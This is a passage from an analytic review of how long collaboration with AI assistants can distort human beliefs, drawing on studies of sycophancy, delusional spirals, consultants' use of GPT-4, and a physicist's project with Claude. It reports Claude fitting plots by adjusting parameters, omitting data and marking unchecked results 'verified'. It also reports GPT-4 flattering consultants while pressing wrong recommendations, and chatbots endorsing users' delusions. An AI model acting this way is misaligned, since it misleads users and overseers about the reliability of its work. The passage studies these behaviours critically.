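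This shows that paranoia in a conversation carries over into GPT-4o-mini's replies. It can't show that people are affected the same way, because no people took part and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues conjecture that the loop can bring on mental illness in vulnerable people and affects the wider population more subtly, though they call many aspects of their proposal speculative. Two of them have seen similar dynamics in their own clinics. In the chat logs of 19 users that *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses, users and chatbots influenced each other, but the strongest influence was the chatbot's on its own later messages.

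*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the name "folie à deux" is more figurative than accurate, because in the classical condition a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who isn't psychotic, and an AI can't be psychotic. The feedback that Dohnány and colleagues describe doesn't depend on the diagnosis, and they partly anticipate the objection by using "belief" only as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play a character who has beliefs.

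### From one pair to a population

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) extend the loop to everyone who uses the same AI. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, people adopt some of what the models tell them, and developers train the next models on what those people then write and prefer. They hypothesize that this loop will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

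Their mathematical result is narrower. In the model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which has combined everybody's beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, so they count their own earlier opinions twice. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means "as trustworthy as my own". After one trip around the loop, an opinion comes back multiplied by

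r = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If r is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If r is above 1, the echoes of the earliest measurements grow with every trip, later evidence can't outweigh them, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push r above 1. For the analyst and her assistant alone, N − 1 is 1, so at least one weight would have to exceed 1, for instance because she trusted the AI's estimate more than her own. The theorem therefore gives much more reason to worry about a population than about a single pair.

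It also assumes that people never talk to one another. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group, so the weights may shrink as the group grows. In a simulation, they had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people who consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, the opinions gathered near one extreme. Records of real ChatGPT use were less clear. The variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users, although some updates were followed by a sharper decline. Even a steady decline wouldn't prove lock-in, because people's views also converge when they learn the truth. It remains a conjecture that real populations will lock in false beliefs this way.

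### What interrupts the loop

The main reply to these arguments is that real work interrupts the loop. Chandra and colleagues' user hears only from the bot for a hundred rounds. The analyst has a manager who may ask where the 12% came from, sales records that don't depend on her opinions, and a deadline after which she stops asking the AI. Outside evidence can make a large difference. When Batista and Griffiths had people guess a number rule with GPT-5.1, 29.5% found it if the examples didn't depend on their guesses, compared with 5.9% under the chatbot's default behaviour.

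An early test helps most because it changes what the analyst says to the assistant. In the agreement example, an analyst whose confidence had dropped to 7% after a test would hardly keep proposing the idea. She would voice her doubts, and an agreeable assistant would agree with those. If it still agreed with the idea five times, she would end at 71% as before, because Bayes' rule multiplies the same numbers in either order.

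A deadline is weaker protection because it ends the exchange without correcting anything. An analyst who is short of time may also stop calling installers before she stops using the AI.

Colleagues help if they bring evidence that the exchange between the user and the AI hasn't influenced. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) extends Chandra and colleagues' model with a listener who talks to the user afterwards and assumes she is an ordinary honest informant. In the simulations, users who knew about the AI's sycophancy were almost never deluded, yet they distorted the listener's beliefs 85% to 95% as much as trusting users did. Konigsberg's explanation is that listeners see no reason to challenge views that sound moderate.

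That figure probably overstates the harm. Konigsberg measures how far the listener's belief differs from what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial bot, so a user who sensibly learned nothing from a flattering bot, and had nothing useful to pass on, also counts as a source of distortion. The model still fairly describes a manager who reads only the analyst's summary, though a manager who opens the sales records is in a much better position.

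Programming has frequent interruptions. Faulty code often fails within seconds, whatever the programmer hoped. But a test that the AI wrote to fit the code may pass for the same reason that two chapters supported the 12%. Long-range forecasts and business strategy have few interruptions, because the results arrive years later. Confidential work limits whom a person can ask. A lone researcher with a new theory may know nobody who can judge it, and someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether to leave a marriage may not want to ask anybody else. Review also loses much of its value if the reviewer pastes the draft into the same model and asks whether it looks right.

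### How this differs from automation bias

With automation bias, the machine makes an error and the person fails to catch it. In a loop, the error can start with the person, as the 12% did. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) separates errors that an AI introduces from errors that a user introduces and the AI then sustains and elaborates.

Someone with automation bias would often find the mistake by comparing the output with its source, but a user of the truthful sycophant could verify every statement and still end up believing a falsehood, because the fault is in what the bot left out. More engagement can even make matters worse, since an analyst who conscientiously discusses her idea with the bot five times gets five agreements instead of the one she would get by rubber-stamping a single reply.

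A defender of the tool view could correctly answer that counting an agreement as 2-to-1 evidence is trusting a machine too much. But how much the assistant's answer should count depends on how she asks. It may well deserve to count 2 to 1 if she asks which homeowners buy heat pumps, and for nothing if she announces her idea and asks whether it sounds right. She would do better to ask in a new conversation, before she reveals her view.

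## Whether close engagement helps the human catch the AI's errors

An analyst who discusses her idea with the assistant five times has five chances to notice a mistake, even if the assistant's agreement is worthless each time. The four views differ on whether she will notice more mistakes than someone who pastes in the data and approves the result.

On the tool view, close engagement should help, because people miss a machine's errors when they stop looking for them, and a cyborg keeps looking. On the extension view, it should help as long as she still directs the work, since she has a chance to catch an error each time she decides where the report goes next. On the agent view, the outcome depends on how the model responds to a challenge. If it argues well for wrong answers, questioning it risks persuading her of them. If it gives in easily, she'll lose good answers along with bad ones. On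 the system view, more discussion adds little unless it brings in outside evidence, and it can make her surer of a mistake.

### Consultants who chose their own way of working

The December 2025 working paper that sorted 244 Boston Consulting Group consultants into cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators also compared their results. The researchers scored each consultant's memo on whether it recommended the correct brand for investment and on how persuasive it was.

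| Way of working | Share | People (approximate) | Accuracy | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 14% | 34 | Highest | About equal to the cyborgs |
| Cyborg | 60% | 146 | Below the centaurs | About equal to the centaurs |
| Self-automator | 27% | 66 | Below the centaurs | Lowest |

The cyborgs wrote more persuasive memos than the self-automators but weren't the most accurate group. Neither Candelon and colleagues nor Walsh reports how large the gaps between groups were, or whether the cyborgs were more accurate than the self-automators. Candelon and colleagues report that some cyborgs asked the AI to check its own work and then accepted its confident justification of a wrong answer. A centaur who takes only a formula from the AI and does the calculation in Excel could still get a bad formula, but she has no AI recommendation to argue about.

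The comparison can't show that working as a centaur made anyone more accurate, because the consultants chose their own styles. Walsh describes the centaurs as people who knew which questions they wanted answered and relied on their own expertise, so they may already have been better at this kind of problem. Skilled consultants might, for example, pick the right brand 80% of the time and the others 60%, whichever style they use. If three quarters of the centaurs but only a quarter of the cyborgs were skilled, the centaurs would score 75% and the cyborgs 65%. Some consultants may also have become cyborgs because the case confused them and they turned to the AI at every stage.

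There were also only 34 centaurs, compared with 146 cyborgs. If people in both groups were each about 75% likely to choose correctly, a gap of up to 16 percentage points between the groups could easily arise by chance.

The ranking also doesn't show that the centaurs did better than they would have without AI. Lifshitz, who co-wrote the study, reports that consultants who used AI to analyse brand performance and make recommendations performed worse than those who didn't, but evaluators found their answers more persuasive because they were so well written. A manager who judges the analyst's report by how well it reads may therefore be more likely to approve a mistake.

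### What GPT-4 wrote when consultants questioned it

A companion study looked at what happened when consultants tried to check GPT-4's answers. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, who were choosing which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. Many of the employees asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions, or pointed out inconsistencies.

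GPT-4's replies escalated in three stages. It first added statistics and other information that supported its recommendation. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of effort and transparency, but kept the recommendation. If the questions continued, it used a wider range of appeals, and the exchange came to resemble a sales pitch. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

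The researchers classified the model's tactics under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to credibility included playing down an error while apologising for it, or telling the consultant that the data were missing. Appeals to logic included precise-looking figures and comparisons that supported the original conclusion. Appeals to emotion included praise and frequent use of "we". In a summary on State of AI, the consultant Brandon Sneider counts 14 tactics and notes that the researchers deliberately set a task beyond GPT-4's abilities.

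Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?*, a less direct source, reports 132 attempts to validate an answer. That would be fewer than two per consultant, so few consultants could have gone through all three stages unless one attempt often covered several prompts.

These codes describe what the model wrote, so they can't show how many consultants it persuaded. To measure that, the researchers would have needed each consultant's judgement just before and after a challenge, and a comparison group whose assistant answered the same challenges neutrally. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, told Walsh that people end up persuaded or worn down. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says only that a flood of unrequested data "could" overwhelm users. In the larger study, Candelon and colleagues add that some cyborgs were convinced by wrong answers, but they don't say how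 many.

There is some evidence that the first stage can work. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* reports on a study in which nearly 77,000 British participants talked to chatbots. The chatbots convinced people by overwhelming them with information, even when some of it was untrue. But the participants were discussing politics, and a consultant with the client's accounts open in front of her may be harder to overwhelm.

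The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) objects that the researchers studied a model from 2023, and doubts that their task has a correct answer. If he is right about the task, GPT-4 was sometimes defending a reasonable opinion, and the accuracy ranking of the three styles means less. He also thinks the model was only doing what people do when someone tells them to validate an answer. This is a good objection to the word "bombing". If the analyst asks why the assistant forecasts 12% growth, a longer argument for 12% is a fair response. It becomes a problem when she takes the argument's length as evidence that the number is right.

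### An assistant that is wrong at random

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) avoided the problem of self-chosen styles by controlling when the assistant was wrong. In three experiments, they gave people seven questions that invite a quick wrong answer. A question of this type might be how much a thermostat costs if it and a heat pump cost €1,100 together and the heat pump costs €1,000 more than the thermostat. Most people first think €100, but the answer is €50.

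In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each question. For each question, hidden instructions randomly made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People could ask it anything or ignore it.

The third experiment, with 450 people, added a group who earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right. In this experiment, the figure for working alone comes from a single, randomly placed question that participants answered without an assistant.

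| Percentage of answers correct | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, access to a correct assistant raised people's accuracy by about 25 points, and access to a faulty one lowered it by about 14 (Shaw and Nave round this to 15). These averages include the nearly half of questions on which people never opened the chat. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart.

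People with the assistant were also more confident, at 77% compared with 65%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when they received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, where people rated each answer separately, they were about equally confident whether the assistant had been right or wrong. An analyst who rechecks only the parts of a report she feels unsure about would therefore miss many of the AI's errors.

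In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. Shaw and Nave estimate from all three experiments that this deadline lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points, whether the assistant was right, wrong or absent. It hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice (72.3% with the deadline and 74.6% without). Frequent users of a correct assistant still got 71.3% of questions right under the deadline, compared with 32.6% for people working alone.

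Payment and feedback helped more. People rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, up from 20.0%, and they accepted slightly more of the right ones, so they hadn't just become suspicious of everything. But with a faulty assistant they still scored almost 19 points lower than similarly motivated people working alone. Shaw and Nave always gave the payment and feedback together, so we can't tell which of them caused the improvement.

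The people who trusted AI most were the most likely to accept its errors. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were less likely to do so.

### Whether following a wrong answer is "surrender"

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person deliberately delegates part of a task, for example to a calculator, and keeps thinking. When people opened the chat and it gave a wrong answer, they submitted that answer 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender.

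That measure can't show whether people scrutinized the assistant's answer. The assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of first, and more than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong. Someone who works out €100 by herself and then gets the same answer from the assistant is counted as having surrendered, even though she thought about the question first. The 14-point drop is better evidence of harm than the 73.2%, because it compares people with a faulty assistant to people who had none.

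A defender of the tool view could also say that "automation bias" already covers this. Shaw and Nave answer that automation bias refers to specific errors, whereas surrender is a broader disposition to depend on the AI. But their experiments consist of seven short questions in one sitting, which is much better evidence of specific errors than of a broad disposition.

And it can be sensible to follow an assistant without checking it, as Shaw and Nave accept. If it is right a proportion q of the time, people in the first experiment would on average score

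71.0 × q + 31.5 × (1 − q)

Participants averaged 51% with an assistant that was right half the time, compared with 45.8% alone, even though they missed most of its errors. If they followed the assistant equally readily at other levels of reliability, they would do better with it than alone whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. The result would be different for a report in which the harm from one wrong growth rate can outweigh the benefit of many correct ones.

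The experiments are better evidence about accepting answers than about close engagement. Accuracy depended more on whether the assistant was right among people who used it more, but they chose how much to use it, so heavier use may not have caused the difference. Each puzzle also took only a minute, which left little time for the questioning, redrafting and argument of a sustained partnership.

### Defending an answer and giving in to the user

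GPT-4's defence of its recommendations seems to contradict the evidence that models agree with users too readily. The difference may depend partly on whether the user states a rival answer, which gives the model something to agree with. If the user instead asks it to justify or recheck its answer, the model has mainly its own earlier text to work from, and models tend to stay consistent with that. This can't be the whole explanation, because the consultants also challenged GPT-4 by proposing alternatives, according to Sneider's summary on State of AI.

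GPT-4 could be both sycophantic and stubborn in a single reply. It told consultants "You are correct in your assessment", or something similar, while keeping its original conclusion. Whether a test recorded such a reply as sycophantic or stubborn would depend on whether it scored the tone or the conclusion.

For someone trying to catch errors, the two habits cause the same problem. Suppose that the assistant's first answer is right 70% of the time. Let c be the chance that it changes a wrong answer when the analyst challenges it, and d the chance that it changes a right one. If it keeps its answer, then

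P(first answer right | kept) = 0.7 × (1 − d) / [0.7 × (1 − d) + 0.3 × (1 − c)]

| Response to a challenge | c | d | Chance the first answer was right, if kept | Chance the first answer was right, if changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely changes any answer | 10% | 10% | 70% | 70% |
| Usually changes any answer | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Usually changes wrong answers, rarely right ones | 80% | 10% | 91% | 23% |

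In the first two rows, the analyst learns nothing from whether the assistant keeps or changes its answer. A challenge is informative only if c and d differ, so a useful test must challenge both right and wrong answers and report both rates.

The newer studies described earlier looked for too much agreement with the user, and neither measured how often a model corrects its own mistake when someone points it out. Anthropic's figures suggest that recent Claude models still gave in to some users who pushed back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found such wide differences between models that a finding about GPT-4 may not hold for whichever assistant the analyst uses. A developer could reduce sycophancy by training a model to hold its position, which would lower d but might also lower c, so that the model defends more of its errors.

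### Remedies and the evidence for them

The persuasion study recommends checking facts outside the chat window. Walsh reports no test of this, and the centaurs' accuracy supports it only weakly, since they chose their own style. The number-guessing experiment with GPT-5.1 supports it better, because people did far better when the examples didn't depend on their guesses. People also improved in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where feedback came from outside the conversation, though payment may explain some of the improvement. The analyst could have checked the 12% against installers' sales records, which would probably have exposed the error.

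They also recommend "judge agents", second models that criticise the first one's output. Again, Walsh reports no test. A critic helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first model. Suppose that 10% of the claims in a draft are wrong and the critic catches 80% of errors. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, 2% of the claims will still be wrong afterwards. If half of the errors are ones the critic shares, and it catches none of those, 6% will still be wrong. A model from another company might share fewer of the first model's mistakes. The critic should also be given the sales data, so that it can check the 12% against something outside the draft.

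A third remedy is to form a judgement before asking the AI. Kate Kellogg, who worked on both consultant studies, suggests in Walsh's article on the three styles that companies could make employees answer some default questions before they start a conversation. Neither the consultant studies nor Shaw and Nave tested this. An earlier opinion doesn't fully protect people, because in the autocomplete experiments people whose views the researchers had recorded weeks before still moved towards the assistant's position. A written estimate would at least let the analyst see afterwards that her estimate had changed, but it wouldn't have caught the 12%, because that figure began as her own guess.

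Training people to recognise the model's tactics has weaker support. In the same autocomplete experiments, warning people that the assistant was biased didn't reduce its effect on them. Those warnings covered only the bias, so training on specific tactics might work better. The researchers also suggest asking the model for neutral, academic replies, but this could remove the flattery while leaving the wrong recommendation in place, perhaps making it look more trustworthy.

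Of these remedies, only payment with immediate feedback has had a randomised test of whether people reject an AI's wrong answers. It is also the hardest to use on a market report, because nobody can tell the analyst within seconds whether the demand forecast is right. Her firm could still give her feedback on the parts that someone can check quickly, such as sources, sums and figures from the client's own records.

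### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether close engagement helps, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of working. One group would work with the AI throughout, a second would use it only for selected subtasks, a third would hand over the whole job and review the result, and a fourth would have no AI. The first three groups would receive drafts and answers with planted errors that people could detect by checking the source documents. The researchers would count both the errors people caught and the correct statements they rejected, since a person could catch every error by rejecting everything.

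The experiment would also need to vary how the assistant responds to challenges. Within each AI group, some people would get an assistant that defends its answers, others one that gives in, and others one that changes mainly its wrong answers. Participants would record their beliefs and confidence before and after every challenge, which would show whether the assistant's defence changes minds. Half of the participants would receive independent sales records halfway through.

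If cyborgs caught more errors than self-automators with all three assistants, the result would favour the tool view. If their advantage disappeared or reversed with the assistant that defends its answers, the result would favour the agent view. The system view would gain support if the sales records affected error-catching more than the amount of discussion did. Testing the extension view would also require a measure of who steered, such as how often the person changed the direction of the work. It would gain support if the cyborgs who steered most also caught the most errors.

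An experiment with one right-or-wrong recommendation per person needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. That is ten times the number of centaurs in the consultant study. Planting many errors in each report would reduce the number needed, by an amount that depends on how much people differ. Some participants would drift from their assigned style, so the fairest comparison would be between the groups as assigned. To test sustained partnerships, the experiment would have to run for weeks, long enough for an early mistake to get into later chapters.

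## Whether long collaboration distorts the human's beliefs

An early mistake can outlast the report if the analyst comes to believe it. She may use the 12% in her next job and repeat it to colleagues who never saw the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to measure how often conversations with an AI could have such effects. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic.

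### Potential and actual distortion

Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of distortion, which they illustrate with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could distort his beliefs by persuading him that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could distort his value judgements by pressing him to put economic needs above the environment when those aren't his priorities. It could distort his actions, even if he understands the forest and cares about it, by drafting a public comment for him that doesn't express his position.

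A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or what she does after the conversation ends, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and explains his illness to him, and so could mislead him badly even if she always acts in his interest.

One Claude model filtered out conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's belief in a government plot counted as severe, and failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild. The analyst's 12% would probably count as mild, and the study's main figures exclude mild cases.

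The ratings are rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

| What the AI could distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
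|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Users' messages also showed signs of actual distortion. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. Most of these users still believed the theories when the conversation ended. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me".

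Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people may not notice a false belief or may never return to mention it. But misclassification could make the figures too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 10,000, those errors would make up about a fifth of the 0.048%.

The rates are also per conversation, not per person. Suppose 1,000 people each have 1,000 conversations in a year. At 0.076%, 760 of the million conversations would have severe potential. If these were spread at random, about 530 people would have at least one, but all 760 could also belong to one person. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't distinguish these cases or follow a belief from one week to the next.

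### Personal and technical subjects

The potential for distortion was highest in personal matters. About 8% of Claude's conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

The low rate for technical work partly reflects what the researchers set out to measure. A programmer who wrongly believes that her code is secure may have had a purely technical conversation, which the first filter would remove. The study is good evidence that AI seldom validates a programmer's delusions, but much weaker evidence about ordinary false beliefs at work.

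When users' beliefs went wrong, Claude had most often validated something they already believed. The next most common problem was false precision, such as a confident figure for something nobody could know. Claude made things up less often. In most conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, that potential grew as the conversation continued, because users asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. Conversations in which users handed Claude moral judgements or decisions were usually more stable, because users came back with the next decision without the problem necessarily getting worse.

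### Higher approval and an unexplained rise

In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to the average conversation. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of distorted value judgements or actions, probably because those signs often included regret. A person can recognise that a message to an ex-partner didn't sound like her, but a false belief seems true to whoever holds it. Still, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply.

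Users' high approval of distorting replies doesn't necessarily make the next model worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model on 360 invented prompts that invited distortion. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't much change how common distorting replies were, so the reward model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for them nor corrected for it.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the increase took place over several months, and a new model alone should have caused a more sudden change. A shift towards personal subjects can't explain all of the increase either, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

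Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise in the share of troubling conversations to any single cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The share could also rise because a better model draws fewer complaints about plain mistakes. If 5 of every 100 rated conversations are troubling and 50 are complaints, cutting the complaints to 10 raises the troubling share from 5% to 8.3%, even though the number of troubling conversations stays the same.

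### Experiments on agreeable advice

These records can't show whether an agreeable AI changes people's minds or whether people with firm opinions seek out agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) addresses this question by comparing people's responses to sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI advice about conflicts with others. People who received the sycophantic advice were significantly less willing to try to repair the conflict. They also trusted the AI more, thought its replies were better and said they would be more likely to use it again.

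One possible reason is that the sycophantic AI's replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. If the analyst complained about a manager who had rejected her forecast, such an assistant might discuss her frustration at length without asking about the manager's reasons. Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, not only vulnerable people.

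The groups differed because of the AI's manner, not the facts of their quarrels, so the advice influenced people for a bad reason. Some who were less willing to make peace may still have been right, since not every quarrel deserves an apology. The results also cover only what people intended to do, and some may have made peace later or never returned to the AI.

Longer trials have mostly studied well-being rather than the accuracy of people's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and report that neither found lasting benefits to well-being. A person's well-being and the accuracy of her beliefs can change independently, so these results don't show whether sustained use distorts beliefs.

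### A mathematical discovery and a physics paper

Allan Brooks had asked ChatGPT everyday questions for a couple of years, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Then, over about three weeks in May 2025, he came to believe that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and that the future of the world was in his hands. ChatGPT encouraged him throughout, according to Longreads' summary of an investigation by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman. His growing certainty resembles the spirals in Chandra and colleagues' model of an ideal reasoner.

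Brooks had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025), and he broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told the journalists that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that what they are saying has become absurd. Gemini may have helped partly because it hadn't taken part in those three weeks of conversation.

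Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, spent the last two weeks of December 2025 directing Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation, which he described in a 2026 article on Anthropic's website. When electrons and positrons collide, debris sprays out in a shape that physicists describe with a number called the C-parameter. Schwartz wanted to correct the prediction at a point in the C-parameter's distribution where the usual approximations fail. He chose a problem that he was confident he could solve himself. He gave Claude only written instructions and never edited its files, so the record shows what the model could do under direction.

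After three days, Claude had produced a professional-looking 20-page draft with equations and plots. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them differ. Later it made a convincing plot of the uncertainties by leaving out a contribution it considered too large and smoothing the curve. It also wrote "verified" about results it hadn't checked. If he pressed it hard enough, it gave him the answer he seemed to want.

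The most serious error was in the formula that the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz didn't notice at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. Once he told Claude which part to derive again, it corrected the formula.

| | Brooks | Schwartz |
|---|---|---|
| AI | ChatGPT | Claude Opus 4.5 |
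| Duration | About three weeks | Two weeks |
| Problem | A formula he believed was new | A calculation he was confident he could do himself |
| Checks reported | Gemini, which helped him to break free | His own expertise, standard tests in the field, GPT and Gemini |
| Result | A false belief that he later abandoned | A published paper for which he took full responsibility |

Agreement between theory and simulation is usually good evidence, but here Claude could adjust the theory's curve until it matched. The standard tests in Schwartz's field were more useful because a correct formula has to pass them regardless of what result anyone hopes for, and each test exposed mistakes. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. They caught some of its errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. But in a few places all three models missed the same terms, which Schwartz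 found himself.

These two cases can't establish that expertise protected Schwartz or that a lack of checks harmed Brooks, because the men also used different models, chose different problems and had different reasons for working on them. Schwartz was testing an AI, so he was looking for mistakes. Separating the effects of expertise and checking would also require cases of experts who didn't check and amateurs who did.

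Both cases are also known because of how they ended. Journalists reported on a man who thought he had to save the world, and a physicist wrote about a project that succeeded. An expert who accepted a wrong formula and never found out could not have reported the error. Schwartz is also describing his own project, and his account appeared on the website of the company that makes Claude.

### Chat logs from users who developed delusions

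Brooks later helped researchers find other people with similar experiences. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 users. They found the users through a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, a support group called the Human Line Project, and referrals from journalists. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

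This selection suits a study of what happens in severe cases, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are. The study also has no comparison group. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, but nobody knows how often they do so in long conversations with people who never become deluded. Some of the 19 had already appeared in news reports, so the logs and the press coverage aren't entirely independent evidence.

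Nine of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. This is a more extreme form of the immersion that early users of Loom reported. Conversations tended to last more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to write them.

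In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues used what appear to be the same logs to ask who influenced whom. An experiment that tried to make people delusional would be unethical, so they tested whether one side's delusional messages helped to predict the other's. A model in which the chatbot influenced the user fitted the logs significantly better than one in which it only echoed the user. In their model, the influence of a delusional message after k further turns is

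β × e^(−λk)

where β is its initial strength and λ is how fast it fades. The table uses their estimates for an average user. The numbers are increases in the log-odds that a later message will be delusional, so 0.7 roughly doubles the odds.

| Influence of a delusional message | At first | After three turns |
|---|---|---|
| User's message on the chatbot | 5.68 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot's message on the user | 1.25 | 0.09 |
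| User's message on her own later ones | 1.01 | 0.42 |
| Chatbot's message on its own later ones | 1.25 | 0.56 |

The user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but this effect fades almost at once, while the chatbot goes on repeating itself. Training a model to be consistent could therefore make a delusion last longer. Starting a new conversation might interrupt the delusion by removing the chatbot's earlier messages, although the researchers didn't test this. One user in the logs got around such a reset by pasting the same text into new conversations to bring back the chatbot's personality.

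Prediction doesn't prove cause, because something outside the conversation, such as several nights without sleep, could make a person's messages more delusional and also draw more extreme replies from the chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a discussion of whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate clinical condition, uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause it.

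### Old conversations with newer models

Most of the identified chatbots in these logs were GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models behave better by having them write the chatbot's next reply in 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users. A second model judged the replies, and the researchers counted how often each newer model did things such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.

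The original chatbots did so in 86.2% of the replies tested, and GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%. But the researchers had picked these passages because the original chatbots behaved badly in them, so almost any second attempt would look better. When they ran GPT-4o itself again, its rate was only 50.3%. GPT-5.4 is still a large improvement on that fairer baseline, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 64.1%, and a version of Grok 4.20, at about 70%, did worse than the rerun of GPT-4o.

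The behaviour was more common in longer conversations. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose by about 4 percentage points with each additional 100 earlier messages, even after the researchers controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. A test of twenty messages may therefore make a model look safer than it would be in the sixth week of a project. However, the replays involved no live users, so they measure only what the models write and can't show how users' beliefs would change.

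### What remains unknown about work

Experimental evidence suggests that an agreeable AI giving personal advice can change what people intend to do, at least briefly. The companionship logs show severe delusions developing alongside chatbots that encouraged them, but not how often this happens or how much the chatbots contributed. The evidence about work is thinner. The autocomplete experiments showed that biased writing help can shift opinions within one session, and Schwartz's project showed that an AI can produce convincing errors for two weeks. None of these studies measured whether people's beliefs about their own work became less accurate over months.

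A technical subject doesn't guarantee safety either. Brooks was discussing mathematics, and nine of the 19 users in the logs believed they had made scientific discoveries. Their projects, like many long-range forecasts, seem to have lacked an early test that the idea could have failed.

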